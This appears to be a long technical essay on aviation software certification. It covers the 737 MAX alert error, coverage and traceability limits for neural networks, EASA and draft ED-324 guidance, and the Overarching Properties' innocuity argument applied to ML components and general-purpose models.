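The display software linked the alert to an optional indicator, so the alert worked only on aircraft that had the indicator. FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max crew not alerted to sensor misalignment* reports that Indonesian accident investigators found the software "did not correctly implement" the alert.

| Optional indicator fitted? | Sensors disagree? | Alert required | Alert delivered |
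|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On | On |
| Yes | No | Off | Off |
| No | Yes | On | Off |
| No | No | Off | Off |

Boeing discovered the error in August 2017. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the aircraft for the US Congress, found that the company decided the missing alert was not a safety problem and postponed the fix until 2020. Boeing did not tell the airlines or the FAA. It drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it, and a manual it supplied to the airline Lion Air a year later still described the alert as working. More than 80 percent of the fleet lacked the indicator, so the committee estimated that about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert by late October 2018.

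On 29 October, one of them crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, mechanics had replaced its left sensor with one that read 21 degrees wrong, more than twice the alert's threshold. An automatic flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to the false readings, but the Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of a working alert had reduced the crew's awareness of the situation.

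Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety. But the FAA's acting administrator told the committee that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft Boeing built, whether or not safety regulations required it. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that Boeing later added the alert to the crew's reference handbook as a possible sign of an unreliable airspeed reading.

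Finding the error required a test in the third row of the table. In simplified form, the delivered logic turned the alert on if the aircraft had the indicator and the sensors disagreed. Two tests on an aircraft with the indicator, one with the sensors agreeing and one with them disagreeing, would have satisfied statement and decision coverage. MC/DC would also have required a test with disagreeing sensors and no indicator. In that test, a tester working from the original requirement would have expected an alert and seen none.

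That tester would have passed the software if the detailed requirements contained the same mistake. Boeing blamed its supplier, Collins Aerospace, for linking the alert to the indicator, but Boeing began its own correction by revising the design requirements for Collins. The mistake may therefore have started in the requirements rather than the code. Either way, a reviewer who checked only that the optional indicator and its code were properly off would have missed the effect on the alert.

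### Applying the conditions to a purchased AI model

The rules for bought components normally require a documented list of features, a physical or logical switch for each, and stable behaviour while a switch is off. The authorities relax the switch requirement when the buyer can show that a feature is harmless, but the buyer must still know that the feature exists. An AI model in an aircraft would count as software, so this hardware guidance would not apply to it directly. Its conditions are still a useful test of whether a purchased model could qualify for similar treatment.

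A general-purpose model has no complete list of features. A chip's designers chose to include a USB controller and can describe it in a manual, but a model acquires its abilities in training. Its developer learns about many of them only by testing for what the testers thought to look for, and a user may later find another by wording a request differently. Chip manuals are incomplete too, which is partly why the FAA recommends safety nets, but they are at least based on a design. Errata are also harder to write for a model. Engineers can usually specify the conditions that trigger a chip defect, whereas a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

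Buyers can leave out equipment around a model, such as the internet connection, the camera input or the software that lets it operate other systems. An engineer can list these features, disconnect them and check that they stay disconnected, much as with the USB controller. No setting removes the model's ability to write computer code or give medical advice. Developers can filter its answers or train it to refuse such requests, but the ability remains in the weights.

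Stability depends on what the buyer controls. A buyer with its own copy of the weights can freeze them and regularly compare them with a stored copy, as it would with a chip's critical settings. A buyer that uses the model on the developer's servers depends on the developer not to change it. Further training by the buyer is similar to modifying a chip's microcode, because the developer tested a different model.

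A restriction on a model may fail even if the model is frozen. An instruction to answer only questions about checklists, for example, enters the model as text along with the question, and its effect can depend on how someone words the question. By contrast, a USB controller without power stays off regardless of what the map program is doing.

A popular model's use as a chatbot would give some of its surplus capabilities a service history, but that history would be limited evidence for avionics. Members of the public ask different questions from pilots, and many wrong answers probably go unnoticed or unreported. A new version would also need its own evidence that the service history is relevant, and AI developers replace their models often.

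The 737 MAX error suggests that restricting a model could also disable functions that are required. Suppose an airline uses a model to summarise messages for the crew, with a filter that blocks violent content. The filter might also remove a report of a bomb threat. Testers would have to check that every required function works with the restrictions in place, as well as that the unwanted abilities are off.

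An independent safety net is the easiest of these measures to adapt to AI because it needs neither a list of features nor a switch for each. It works for the gear warning because a simple chip can detect a missed deadline. That chip would not detect a fluent but wrong summary that a model gave the crew on time. A safety net for that error would need an independent way to tell that the summary was wrong.

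## Why tracing fails for small neural networks in aircraft

DO-178C's tracing rules are already hard to apply to a neural network with only one job. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center trained a network to recognise airport signs and tried to meet DO-178C's objectives with it. They found that a network can satisfy the rules where a failure would do little harm. Where a failure would do more harm, nobody could link the network's weights to requirements, and the usual coverage measures did not show how it might behave on untested images.

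### The airport-sign detector

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network draws a box around each sign in an image from a forward-facing camera and labels the sign as mandatory (red) or informational (yellow). Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text. The team considered three uses for the network.

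| Use | What the system does | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot aid | Reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns of signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | Supplies signs and positions to the software that steers the aircraft | B or A |

The network's requirements are short. It must recognise signs 10 to 30 pixels high in normal light and clear visibility. It must find at least three signs in an image, finish within 100 milliseconds and detect more than 95 percent of signs correctly.

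The researchers found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they made one with a flight simulator, using four airports and varying the weather and time of day. They kept 500 images and used 55 percent for training, 15 percent for choosing between versions and 30 percent for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. When an early version failed a test, they usually found too few training images of some condition or a misplaced box in the training data, so they corrected the data and trained again. The final network scored above 99 percent on the combined test images.

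That score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 independent real images, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 6 percent of similar ones. The main score is also just the share of signs correctly detected, so a false detection elsewhere in the same image would not lower it. Separate tests did include images without signs, some showing other objects with writing on them, and required the network to report nothing.

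### What changes above Level D

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why the lack of traceability does not block approval at Level D. In the paper's method, engineers train the network, then give the finished model to the software team in place of low-level requirements, which DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, allows. The model specifies a series of simple calculations, so a programmer can write the code directly from it. Nobody can trace the model's weights to, say, the requirement for yellow signs, but a Level D applicant does not have to trace them because the objectives for low-level requirements begin at Level C.

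For the sign detector, the team examined 11 Level D objectives for development and verification and addressed eight of them. Using a network made no difference to the other three, which included compatibility with the aircraft's computer, so the team left those to conventional methods. One of the eight requires high-level requirements to trace to system requirements. The team used the same requirements for both, so it met this objective automatically.

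The FAA has agreed to a similar approach for a real product. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Level D network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this as a method of showing compliance.

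*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, analyses 23 of the objectives that Level C adds. The researchers met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. They could not meet the other five for the network itself, so they justified them through the design of the surrounding system. Those five include tracing low-level requirements upward, identifying derived low-level requirements, and showing that tests cover both the low-level requirements and the code.

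The system has two networks that check the same image independently. Different people built them, using different designs, programming languages and flight simulators, to make shared mistakes less likely. A conventional program compares their answers and blocks the output if the labels differ or the boxes do not overlap enough. The team argues that each network then needs only Level D evidence, although the whole system is at Level C.

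This arrangement resembles the safety net that the FAA recommends for multicore processors, and it is better than Ariane 5's two identical units. But if both networks mistake the same red billboard for a mandatory sign, the comparison will pass the error on. The team set the overlap threshold to keep the system available at least 95 percent of the time, so two boxes count as agreeing if they share about a third of their combined area. That threshold does not show how many wrong answers the comparison stops.

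EASA may not accept the argument either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will not lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system.

### Why engineers cannot write the low-level requirements

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) argues that tracing is difficult because of the tasks people give to networks. To write low-level requirements for recognising a sign, engineers would have to divide the task into smaller ones, such as finding edges, comparing colours and checking shapes, and specify each exactly. If they could do that well enough, they could program the detector by hand. They use a network because decades of attempts to program computer vision this way produced worse results than training.

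The argument is weaker when engineers already have a working algorithm. Collins used its network to replace a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. An engineer could compare the two at as many points as time allows and treat any large difference as an error. The weights would still not trace to requirements, but the engineer could use the algorithm to find the right answer for any input. The sign detector has no such algorithm, so engineers can check it only against images that people have labelled.

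If the trained model serves as the low-level requirements, code can trace perfectly to it and still contain behaviour that nobody wanted, because the model contains that behaviour too.

### A network with nine weights

A tiny made-up network shows how this happens. It has two inputs. The first, `s`, is the height of a red object in the image, in tens of pixels. The second, `b`, is the brightness of the scene, which is 1 in normal daylight and 2 in strong glare. The network must report a sign if the object is more than 10 and less than 30 pixels high, and nothing otherwise.

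```
 1  bool sign(float s, float b, const float w[9]) {
 2      float h1 = fmaxf(0, w[0]*s + w[1]*b + w[2]);
 3      float h2 = fmaxf(0, w[3]*s + w[4]*b + w[5]);
 4      return w[6]*h1 + w[7]*h2 + w[8] > 0;
 5  }
```

The values `h1` and `h2` are the outputs of two neurons, the small units from which engineers build networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose training has set the nine weights to 1, 0, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −2 and 0. The calculation is then:

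- `h1` = `s` − 1, or zero if that is negative
- `h2` = `s` − `b` − 1, or zero if that is negative
- score = `h1` − 2 × `h2`, with a sign reported if the score is above zero

| Input | Height | Brightness | `h1` | `h2` | Score | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 20 pixels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Sign | Yes |
| Test 2 | 5 pixels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| Test 3 | 40 pixels | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Nothing | Yes |
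| Not tested | 40 pixels | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Sign | No |

In strong glare, the network reports a red truck 40 pixels high as a sign. None of the three tests reveals this, although Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage and MC/DC, because the only decision is the comparison in line 4, which has a single condition. Even if the testers counted the choice inside each `fmaxf` as a decision, the three tests would cover both outcomes of each.

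Full-size networks behave the same way under these measures. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage. In the landing-gear routine, unexecuted lines led the testers to the unwanted code. A network runs nearly all its code for every input, so testers have no unexecuted lines to investigate.

Upward tracing works little better. The lower limit of 10 pixels is visible in the formula for `h1`, but no weight contains the upper limit of 30. The upper limit comes from how the two neurons combine, and it varies with the brightness. The network reports objects up to 10 + 20 × `b` pixels high, which is 30 pixels in normal light, as required, but 50 in strong glare.

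The weight `w[4]` causes the error by making `h2` depend on brightness. Setting it to zero is the closest equivalent to deleting a line of code. But `h2` would then always equal `h1`, the score could never be positive, and the network would never report a sign. The same weight produces the unwanted behaviour and part of the required behaviour. An engineer could repair this network by setting `w[4]` to zero and `w[5]` to −2, but only because the network is small enough to solve on paper.

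The error could easily come from the training data. If every training image had a brightness of 1, then subtracting `b` and 1 would give the same result as subtracting 2. Both versions would score equally well, so training would not favour the correct one.

### Coverage measures for neurons

Researchers have proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, counts a neuron as covered if some test raises its output above a chosen value. Boundary coverage requires tests that push neurons' outputs outside the range recorded during training. A third group of measures adapts MC/DC and requires pairs of tests in which switching one neuron on or off changes the result in the next layer.

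Tests could satisfy any of these measures without revealing the error in the nine-weight network. With zero as the chosen value, Test 3 alone gives complete neuron coverage. If the training images included objects up to 50 pixels high in normal light, `h1` would have ranged from 0 to 4 and `h2` from 0 to 3. The truck in glare gives 3 and 1, which are inside those ranges. Tests 1 and 2 satisfy the adapted MC/DC for `h1` by showing the effect of switching it, and Tests 1 and 3 do the same for `h2`.

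The combination of an `h1` of 3 and an `h2` of 1 is unusual because, in normal light, an `h1` of 3 always comes with an `h2` of 2. A measure that recorded exact combinations could detect this, but large networks have far too many combinations to cover. Dmitriev and colleagues also suggest monitoring neuron ranges in flight to detect abnormal inputs, and expect that such a monitor may have to combine the states of several neurons.

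The case for accepting a neuron measure in place of structural coverage is still unproven. Dmitriev and colleagues list neuron and boundary coverage only as candidates that need further analysis before anyone can assign them to software levels. They used neither in their later Level C study, stating that there were "no relevant metrics" for the detector. To show that a measure finds faults, researchers could plant known errors in a set of networks and check whether test sets with high coverage catch more of them than equally large sets with low coverage.

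Mathematical proof is more promising for networks with few inputs. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a check of a collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a program that can search a whole range of inputs for violations of a stated property. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The same approach would find the truck in glare if an engineer checked whether the nine-weight network could ever report an object more than 30 pixels high.

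Cofer thinks developers might justify even Level A for a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, if they can show that it has no unintended behaviour. He does not think complex vision networks can meet that condition yet. Part of the difficulty is that a property such as "contains no airport sign" is much harder to write as a formula than "height above 30 pixels".

### Weights as data

Training changes a network's weights, which are numbers in memory, but not the program's instructions, so one could argue that rules about untraceable code do not apply to the weights. Aravantinos and Diehl accept the technical distinction between weights and instructions. They divide what would normally be source code into the part engineers write and the weight values that training produces.

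DO-178C already has a category for such data, the parameter data item. This is a file, such as a configuration table, that changes what a program does without changing its executable code. Developers must verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, so moving a function from the code into a table does not exempt it from verification.

If a file has one setting, which tells the gear-warning routine whether an aircraft has floats, testers can try both values. An engineer can work out the behaviour of the nine-weight network with algebra. But the sign detector receives 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible to verify all the resulting behaviour of a large network, so they do not treat the weights as a parameter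 data item.

How the weights are classified affects the result at Level D, where the objective for parameter data items applies but those for low-level requirements do not. The same weights would probably fail as a parameter data item but can pass as low-level requirements, if the authority accepts that classification.

### Tracing the data and the engineers' decisions

Even if the weights cannot be traced, developers can still trace the training data. Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking each item of data to a "domain coverage model", a description of the conditions in which the network will work. A requirement to recognise obstacles in cities is too general for this, because every image would trace to it. Engineers instead divide "city" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each image to the parts it shows. If a part has no images, they know what to collect, and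 if nearly all the images belong to one part, the description is too coarse.

This could have prevented the error in the nine-weight network. An engineer who listed "strong glare" as a condition would have seen that no training image traced to it. But the method depends on someone thinking of glare, and nothing in the images would show that a condition is missing from the list.

The Level C sign-detector study used a similar method. The team wrote requirements for the images and tagged each file with the ones it met. The requirements listed three airports, four types of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. A set of 500 images, the size of the first study's collection, could cover at most 39 percent of them. Covering every pair of conditions is much more realistic, since the largest pair, weather and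 time of day, has only 16 combinations, but it could still miss an error that occurs only when three conditions combine.

Aravantinos and Diehl also propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Developers of neural networks work largely by trial and error. They change the design or the training settings, test the result and keep what works better. Under the proposal, they would link each version to the one before it and record the score that justified the change. A reviewer could then check that every step was an improvement by the same measure. If the team changed the measure, it would have to check the whole chain again.

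A developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. Limiting the size of each step might prevent this, but some designs improve only after several changes. The more basic problem is that the record shows why the engineers preferred version 12 to version 11, but not what version 12 will do in glare.

A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer praised the tracing of versions but objected that links between requirements and training data give no confidence that the finished network will meet the requirements. The objection is fair if the links are the only evidence. In ordinary software, a trace link leads to code that a reviewer can read, but here it leads to an image that influenced the weights in an unknown way. The links can still expose a missing condition before anyone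 trains the network. Aravantinos and Diehl left out interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, because they considered it too immature to supply better links.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach focuses on the training process. It uses the term "learning assurance" for planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in that process. The finished network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new and abnormal inputs.

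The agency developed the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes flight-control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Developers write the requirements, prepare the data, choose the design and the measures of success, train the network and evaluate it on images it has not seen. They then transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and verify that it still performs as it did during development. Finally, someone independently checks that the data met the requirements and that the developers used it correctly.

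Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also expects numerical limits on how much worse a network may perform on new data. If nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, the agency expects extra safety measures. At first, it will accept only networks that developers train on labelled examples before installation, and none at Levels A or B.

These steps replace DO-178C's low-level checks with other evidence. The sign-detector team compared the Level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart for tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, for covering them with tests, or for statement coverage.

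In November 2025, EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation by proposing detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" in response to the EU's AI Act, which regulates high-risk AI systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that the proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and that the consultation would last three months. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) adds that the framework includes both supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

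### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation companies and authorities are also writing a standard for machine learning that could play the role DO-178C plays for ordinary software. EUROCAE and the US standards body SAE International set up a joint committee for it in 2019. EUROCAE calls the document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The standard appears to still be a draft as of October 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publication. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in 2026, lists the standard as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now gives a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting information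 and worked examples to follow in 2027.

The August 2025 draft covers equipment in aircraft and air traffic control. It applies only up to Level C, and only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It leaves out information security and human factors. Developers treat the model and the processing of its data as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent", which has its own requirements. After training and verifying the model, they use DO-178C for the software that runs it.

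The committee presents the draft as a way to "limit" unintended behaviour. In 2023, Cofer described an earlier version in which developers would "show absence of unintended behavior" in the trained model. They would test for such behaviour with new inputs from within the expected conditions, small disturbances to known inputs, and inputs near the edge of those conditions. Absence is a much stronger claim than innocuity, which requires only that unneeded behaviour have no unacceptable impact. The different wording may only reflect different presentations, but "limit" is closer to what such tests can support.

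These tests would be more useful than structural coverage for the nine-weight network. At normal brightness, the network correctly ignores an object 31 pixels high, but if the brightness rises by a tenth, it reports the object as a sign. Testing small disturbances near the size limit would reveal that the limit depends on brightness, even if nobody had thought of glare, while tests on medium-sized objects would miss this.

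The FAA has reservations about the draft's emphasis on the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it would prefer evidence about the finished model, including its precision, its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. It also defines unintended behaviour more narrowly, as the model's output for inputs outside its intended operating conditions. If those conditions include glare, the FAA would count the truck as an error within the intended behaviour. The sign detector can return only boxes and two labels, so both definitions cover wrong answers to a single question. A general-purpose model could also use a surplus capability on an input within its intended operating conditions.

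## Showing that unneeded behaviour is harmless

If engineers cannot delete a network's unneeded behaviour or trace it to a requirement, they could try to show that the behaviour is harmless. The Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for approving aircraft equipment, would let them do so. A company would show that its finished product has three properties instead of meeting a long list of objectives. One of these properties, innocuity, concerns everything in the product that nobody asked for.

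### The three properties and their standing

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the agreed wording:

- Intent means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- Correctness means that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" whenever it operates "under foreseeable operating conditions".
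- Innocuity means that "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" can have "no unacceptable impact".

The desired behaviour is what stakeholders, including safety assessors and regulators, need from the product. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of those needs, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the product itself. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

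The properties grew out of a workshop that the FAA held in December 2015 with industry and government specialists from several countries. The aim was to reduce the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems to a few general ones. The group presented its three properties to the public in September 2016, and reactions ranged from anger to enthusiasm. It then spent two years writing criteria that an authority could use to check a product for the properties. Case studies in 2018 found these criteria deficient, so the group published the properties without them in 2019. Since then, supporters have wanted each applicant to write an explicit argument that its product has the properties. An FAA research summary (2022) lists a published introduction to such arguments and training material for certification engineers.

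No authority has adopted the properties as a standard method. Holloway, who works at NASA, states that his text is not official guidance and that the properties would offer companies an alternative to documents such as DO-178C without replacing them. In July 2026, an FAA-sponsored report still described the FAA and NASA as "considering" the properties as a foundation for approving software that existing standards do not suit. A company that wanted to use them now would have to persuade the authority to accept them, as with any other alternative to DO-178C.

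### From missing requirements to possible harm

In the landing-gear routine, DO-178C requires developers to remove both the bench switch and a statement that copies the altitude into an unused memory location, because neither traces to a requirement. Under innocuity, they would instead have to find out what each could do. The bench switch can silence a warning, so it would still have to be removed. The copying statement could stay if the developers showed that it cannot overwrite anything important or slow the routine too much.

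Holloway gives two reasons for allowing unneeded parts. A company may want to reuse an existing component but need only some of its features. Innocuity also provides a second check that derived requirements do not introduce safety problems.

The correctness statement applies only "under foreseeable operating conditions", but the innocuity statement omits that phrase. Taken literally, the innocuity statement means that a product fails to meet it if an unneeded part could do serious harm, even if only in a situation that nobody foresaw. The assessors might never discover this failure. Holloway also warns against assessing the unneeded parts in isolation, because they may interact with the needed ones. The safety assessment has to cover the whole product.

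Unneeded parts of a neural network can be hard to separate from needed ones. In the nine-weight network, the weight that caused the unwanted behaviour also helped produce the required behaviour, so an engineer could not have assessed it separately as an unneeded part.

### A runway alignment system at Level A

Engineers at GE tried to get around this problem in the FAA-sponsored report. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and on each wing feed three separate perception units. In each unit, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a neural network calculates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose to the runway. A flight management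 computer uses the three sets of numbers to send steering corrections to the autopilot.

The authors considered one version with a person who can override the autopilot and one without. They assumed Level A for both, because a failure could be catastrophic and they wanted a demanding test of their method. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE stops at Level C, so it would not cover such a system.

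Their argument for innocuity concerns the network's behaviour instead of its parts. It has two premises:

1. The safety assessment identifies every behaviour of the network component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. Requirements deal with each of these behaviours, either in the component itself or in the equipment that receives its output.

If both premises are true and the equipment meets the requirements, no unacceptable behaviour remains, regardless of which weights might have produced it. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that an assessment has found every failure condition. They list six, two each for the whole system, the perception units and the network, and say that the list is incomplete.

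They do make the premise easier to meet by defining failures by their effects. They count a network's wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen as a failure if it could cause a failure higher up in the system, even though such errors are normal for these networks. The component outputs only two numbers, so its harmful effects are easy to describe: the numbers can be wrong, late or missing. The causes, such as glare or tyre marks, are much harder to list.

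### The evidence for innocuity

The authors support the argument with a hazard assessment and a few example requirements. One requires the training data to include every known natural image variation that could affect the output. They treat the quality of this requirement as outside the scope of their work. Another requires the flight management computer to announce a failure when all three sets of numbers disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They report no test of this comparison or of the input filters.

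The comparison could easily miss an error. Suppose the three units place the aircraft 0, 0 and 6 metres from the centre line. Two agree, so the requirement triggers no announcement, and the computer could reasonably follow the pair. If the units report 6, 6 and 0 metres, two still agree, but the pair may be wrong. A wet, reflective runway could mislead several cameras at once, particularly if the networks were trained on the same images. The sign-detector team had different people build its two networks to reduce this risk, but the runway paper includes no such requirement.

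Detecting the error might not be enough either. The hazard assessment rates the loss of steering data as catastrophic, the same rating it gives false data, and an input filter that rejects a strange image leaves its unit without an output. A pilot who is watching could take over, but in the version without one, another system would have to steer, and the paper does not specify that system.

The report measures a single network's accuracy. The network learned from 179,327 simulated images of one runway, taken from a camera on the right wing, which the software shrank to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. The report compares it with four networks, each trained in only one condition. The figures are squared errors for distance and angle combined, so lower is better.

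| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |

The network trained on all conditions had the lowest error of any network at night, but that was still four to six times its error in the other conditions. If the night figure came entirely from error in the distance, measured in metres, the typical error would be about 4 metres. An average does not show how large the worst errors were, or how often three units would make the same error.

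These results concern correctness, because the network's allocated function is to estimate the aircraft's position. The failures in the innocuity argument are also mostly wrong or missing position estimates. The network outputs only two numbers, so it has little surplus capability for the argument to address. The report therefore shows how engineers might contain a network's mistakes at Level A, but hardly tests how they would deal with abilities nobody asked for.

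Paul and colleagues also do not know how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to design a good filter, or how to state a network's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor. They want better ways to check that a set of images represents the real operating conditions, and to detect failures during operation.

### Two simpler systems

The same group first used this argument for a Level D system. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes a backup battery that powers an aircraft's data recorder for several minutes if the normal supply fails. Two networks estimate the battery's charge and ageing so that mechanics need to service it less often. In this version of the argument, requirements on the network component alone had to deal with every failure. The runway system also needed downstream equipment, because a network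 cannot detect from a single image that its own answer is wrong.

The authors called their argument an "ad-hoc solution" because they had no way to identify the unneeded parts of a network. As evidence, they proposed having a reviewer confirm that the safety assessment had found all the failures and that the requirements covered them. That may be enough for a battery monitor whose failures have only minor effects. At Level A, a reviewer's confirmation that no failures were missed would be weak evidence for the argument's most important premise.

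Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), at the University of Stuttgart, went further in measuring what a network does with inputs it was not built for. *ML meets aerospace* describes their system, which identifies devices connected to an aircraft's computers by measuring how their voltage changes with current. It is meant to recognise light-emitting diodes (LEDs) of four colours and then assign them lighting tasks. The researchers considered it for cabin lighting at Level D and emergency lighting at Level A. If the system mistook another device for an LED, it could send the wrong commands and start a fire.

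One network, the classifier, can only output LED colours. It identified every LED in the training and validation data correctly, but its accuracy fell to 83.3 percent on artificially aged LEDs. It also labelled every motor and every empty socket as an LED, usually with almost complete confidence, although nobody had required it to name a colour for a motor.

The researchers therefore placed a second network, an autoencoder, in front of the classifier. The autoencoder compresses each measurement and tries to rebuild it, which works well only for measurements like those in its training data. The error was typically about 0.00006 for an intact LED and 0.1 for an unknown device, so a simple threshold could keep the motors' measurements from reaching the classifier. However, a different type of green LED passed as normal because its electrical properties were so similar to a blue LED's, and the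 classifier got some of these green LEDs wrong.

Luettig and colleagues also wrote an argument based on the three properties and marked its "defeaters", the reasons someone might doubt it. They had no guidelines for listing the devices somebody might plug in and no measure of when they had tested enough. They were also unsure whether they had covered every source of unintended behaviour. The first premise of the runway argument has the same gap, but the Stuttgart study includes a measured example of what an argument can miss because of it.

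### Objections to the properties

Some critics consider the properties too abstract to be practical. In 2025, Daw and Holloway replied in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the properties are deliberately general, so that companies can apply them to technologies that existing standards do not cover. They also say the ideas are not new, because most safety standards already aim for products that do what they should and nothing else. They list 14 case studies, including a system that keeps drones out of forbidden areas, software that generates code, and several neural networks.

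The list is good evidence that engineers can write arguments of this kind for very different products. It is weaker evidence that the arguments can support approval, because the summaries describe research and demonstrations and mention no authority approving a product on this basis. Daw and Holloway also helped write several of the case studies, so they are not neutral judges.

A harder objection to answer is that reviewers might judge the same argument differently. Reviewers using a checklist at least check the same items, but when they assess an argument, one may accept that a list of failures is complete while another does not. Holloway conceded in 2019 that the usual ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and require training and experience.

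Daw and Holloway reply that a checklist works only when people already agree on what to check. For a new technology, applicants have to justify both the objectives and the work they did to meet them, and reviewers have to assess that reasoning. They add that an explicit argument makes gaps easier to spot. Their reply explains why nobody has a good checklist for neural networks yet, but it does not show that two reviewers would reach the same decision.

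Their battery monitor example illustrates the difficulty. They report that later work on the monitor established innocuity but could not fully establish intent or correctness. But in their 2023 report, Paul and colleagues derived innocuity from correctness and the two premises. Unless the later work used a different argument, a reviewer could fairly reject the claim of innocuity. Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by giving several review teams the same arguments, some with deliberate flaws, and counting how often the teams find the flaws and agree on the outcome.

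### Examining behaviours one by one

The first premise is much harder to support for a general-purpose model than for the runway network. There is no complete list of the model's surplus capabilities, so assessors cannot show that each one is harmless. They can test the ones they think of, but the results apply only to similar requests. If 10,000 varied requests produced no harmful answer, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harmful answers was below about 3 in 10,000 for requests drawn in the same way. They would know nothing about kinds of request missing from the sample. The Stuttgart classifier's perfect score on LEDs likewise did not show what it would do with a motor.

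It is also not enough for assessors to check a language model's abilities one by one, because the model may combine two harmless abilities into a harmful one. Testing can prove that a model is not innocuous by finding a harmful behaviour that no safeguard contains, but it cannot prove that no such behaviour exists.

### Bounding what the component can do

Holloway's text also allows assessors to account for parts they cannot analyse directly, such as bought components, by identifying limits on them. Engineers could limit the form of a general-purpose model's answers and who or what receives them. They could also limit its permissions, such as the data it may read and the systems it may operate. Assessors would then ask how much harm the model could do within those limits, regardless of why it acted.

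Suppose an airline uses a language model to sort mechanics' defect reports into six categories. A short conventional program accepts the model's answer only if it is one of six codes. The model may be able to write malicious software, but it has no way to pass that software on. The assessors have to consider 30 possible confusions (each of the six categories mistaken for one of the other five), plus missing and late answers. If a brake fault filed under cabin furnishings could delay an urgent repair, the airline could have a mechanic read every report that mentions brakes. The assessors should also assume that errors repeat, because the model might misfile every report containing a certain phrase.

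Knight Capital could have prevented most of its losses this way, even without knowing that Power Peg could still run. The $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions would have had to stop new orders automatically.

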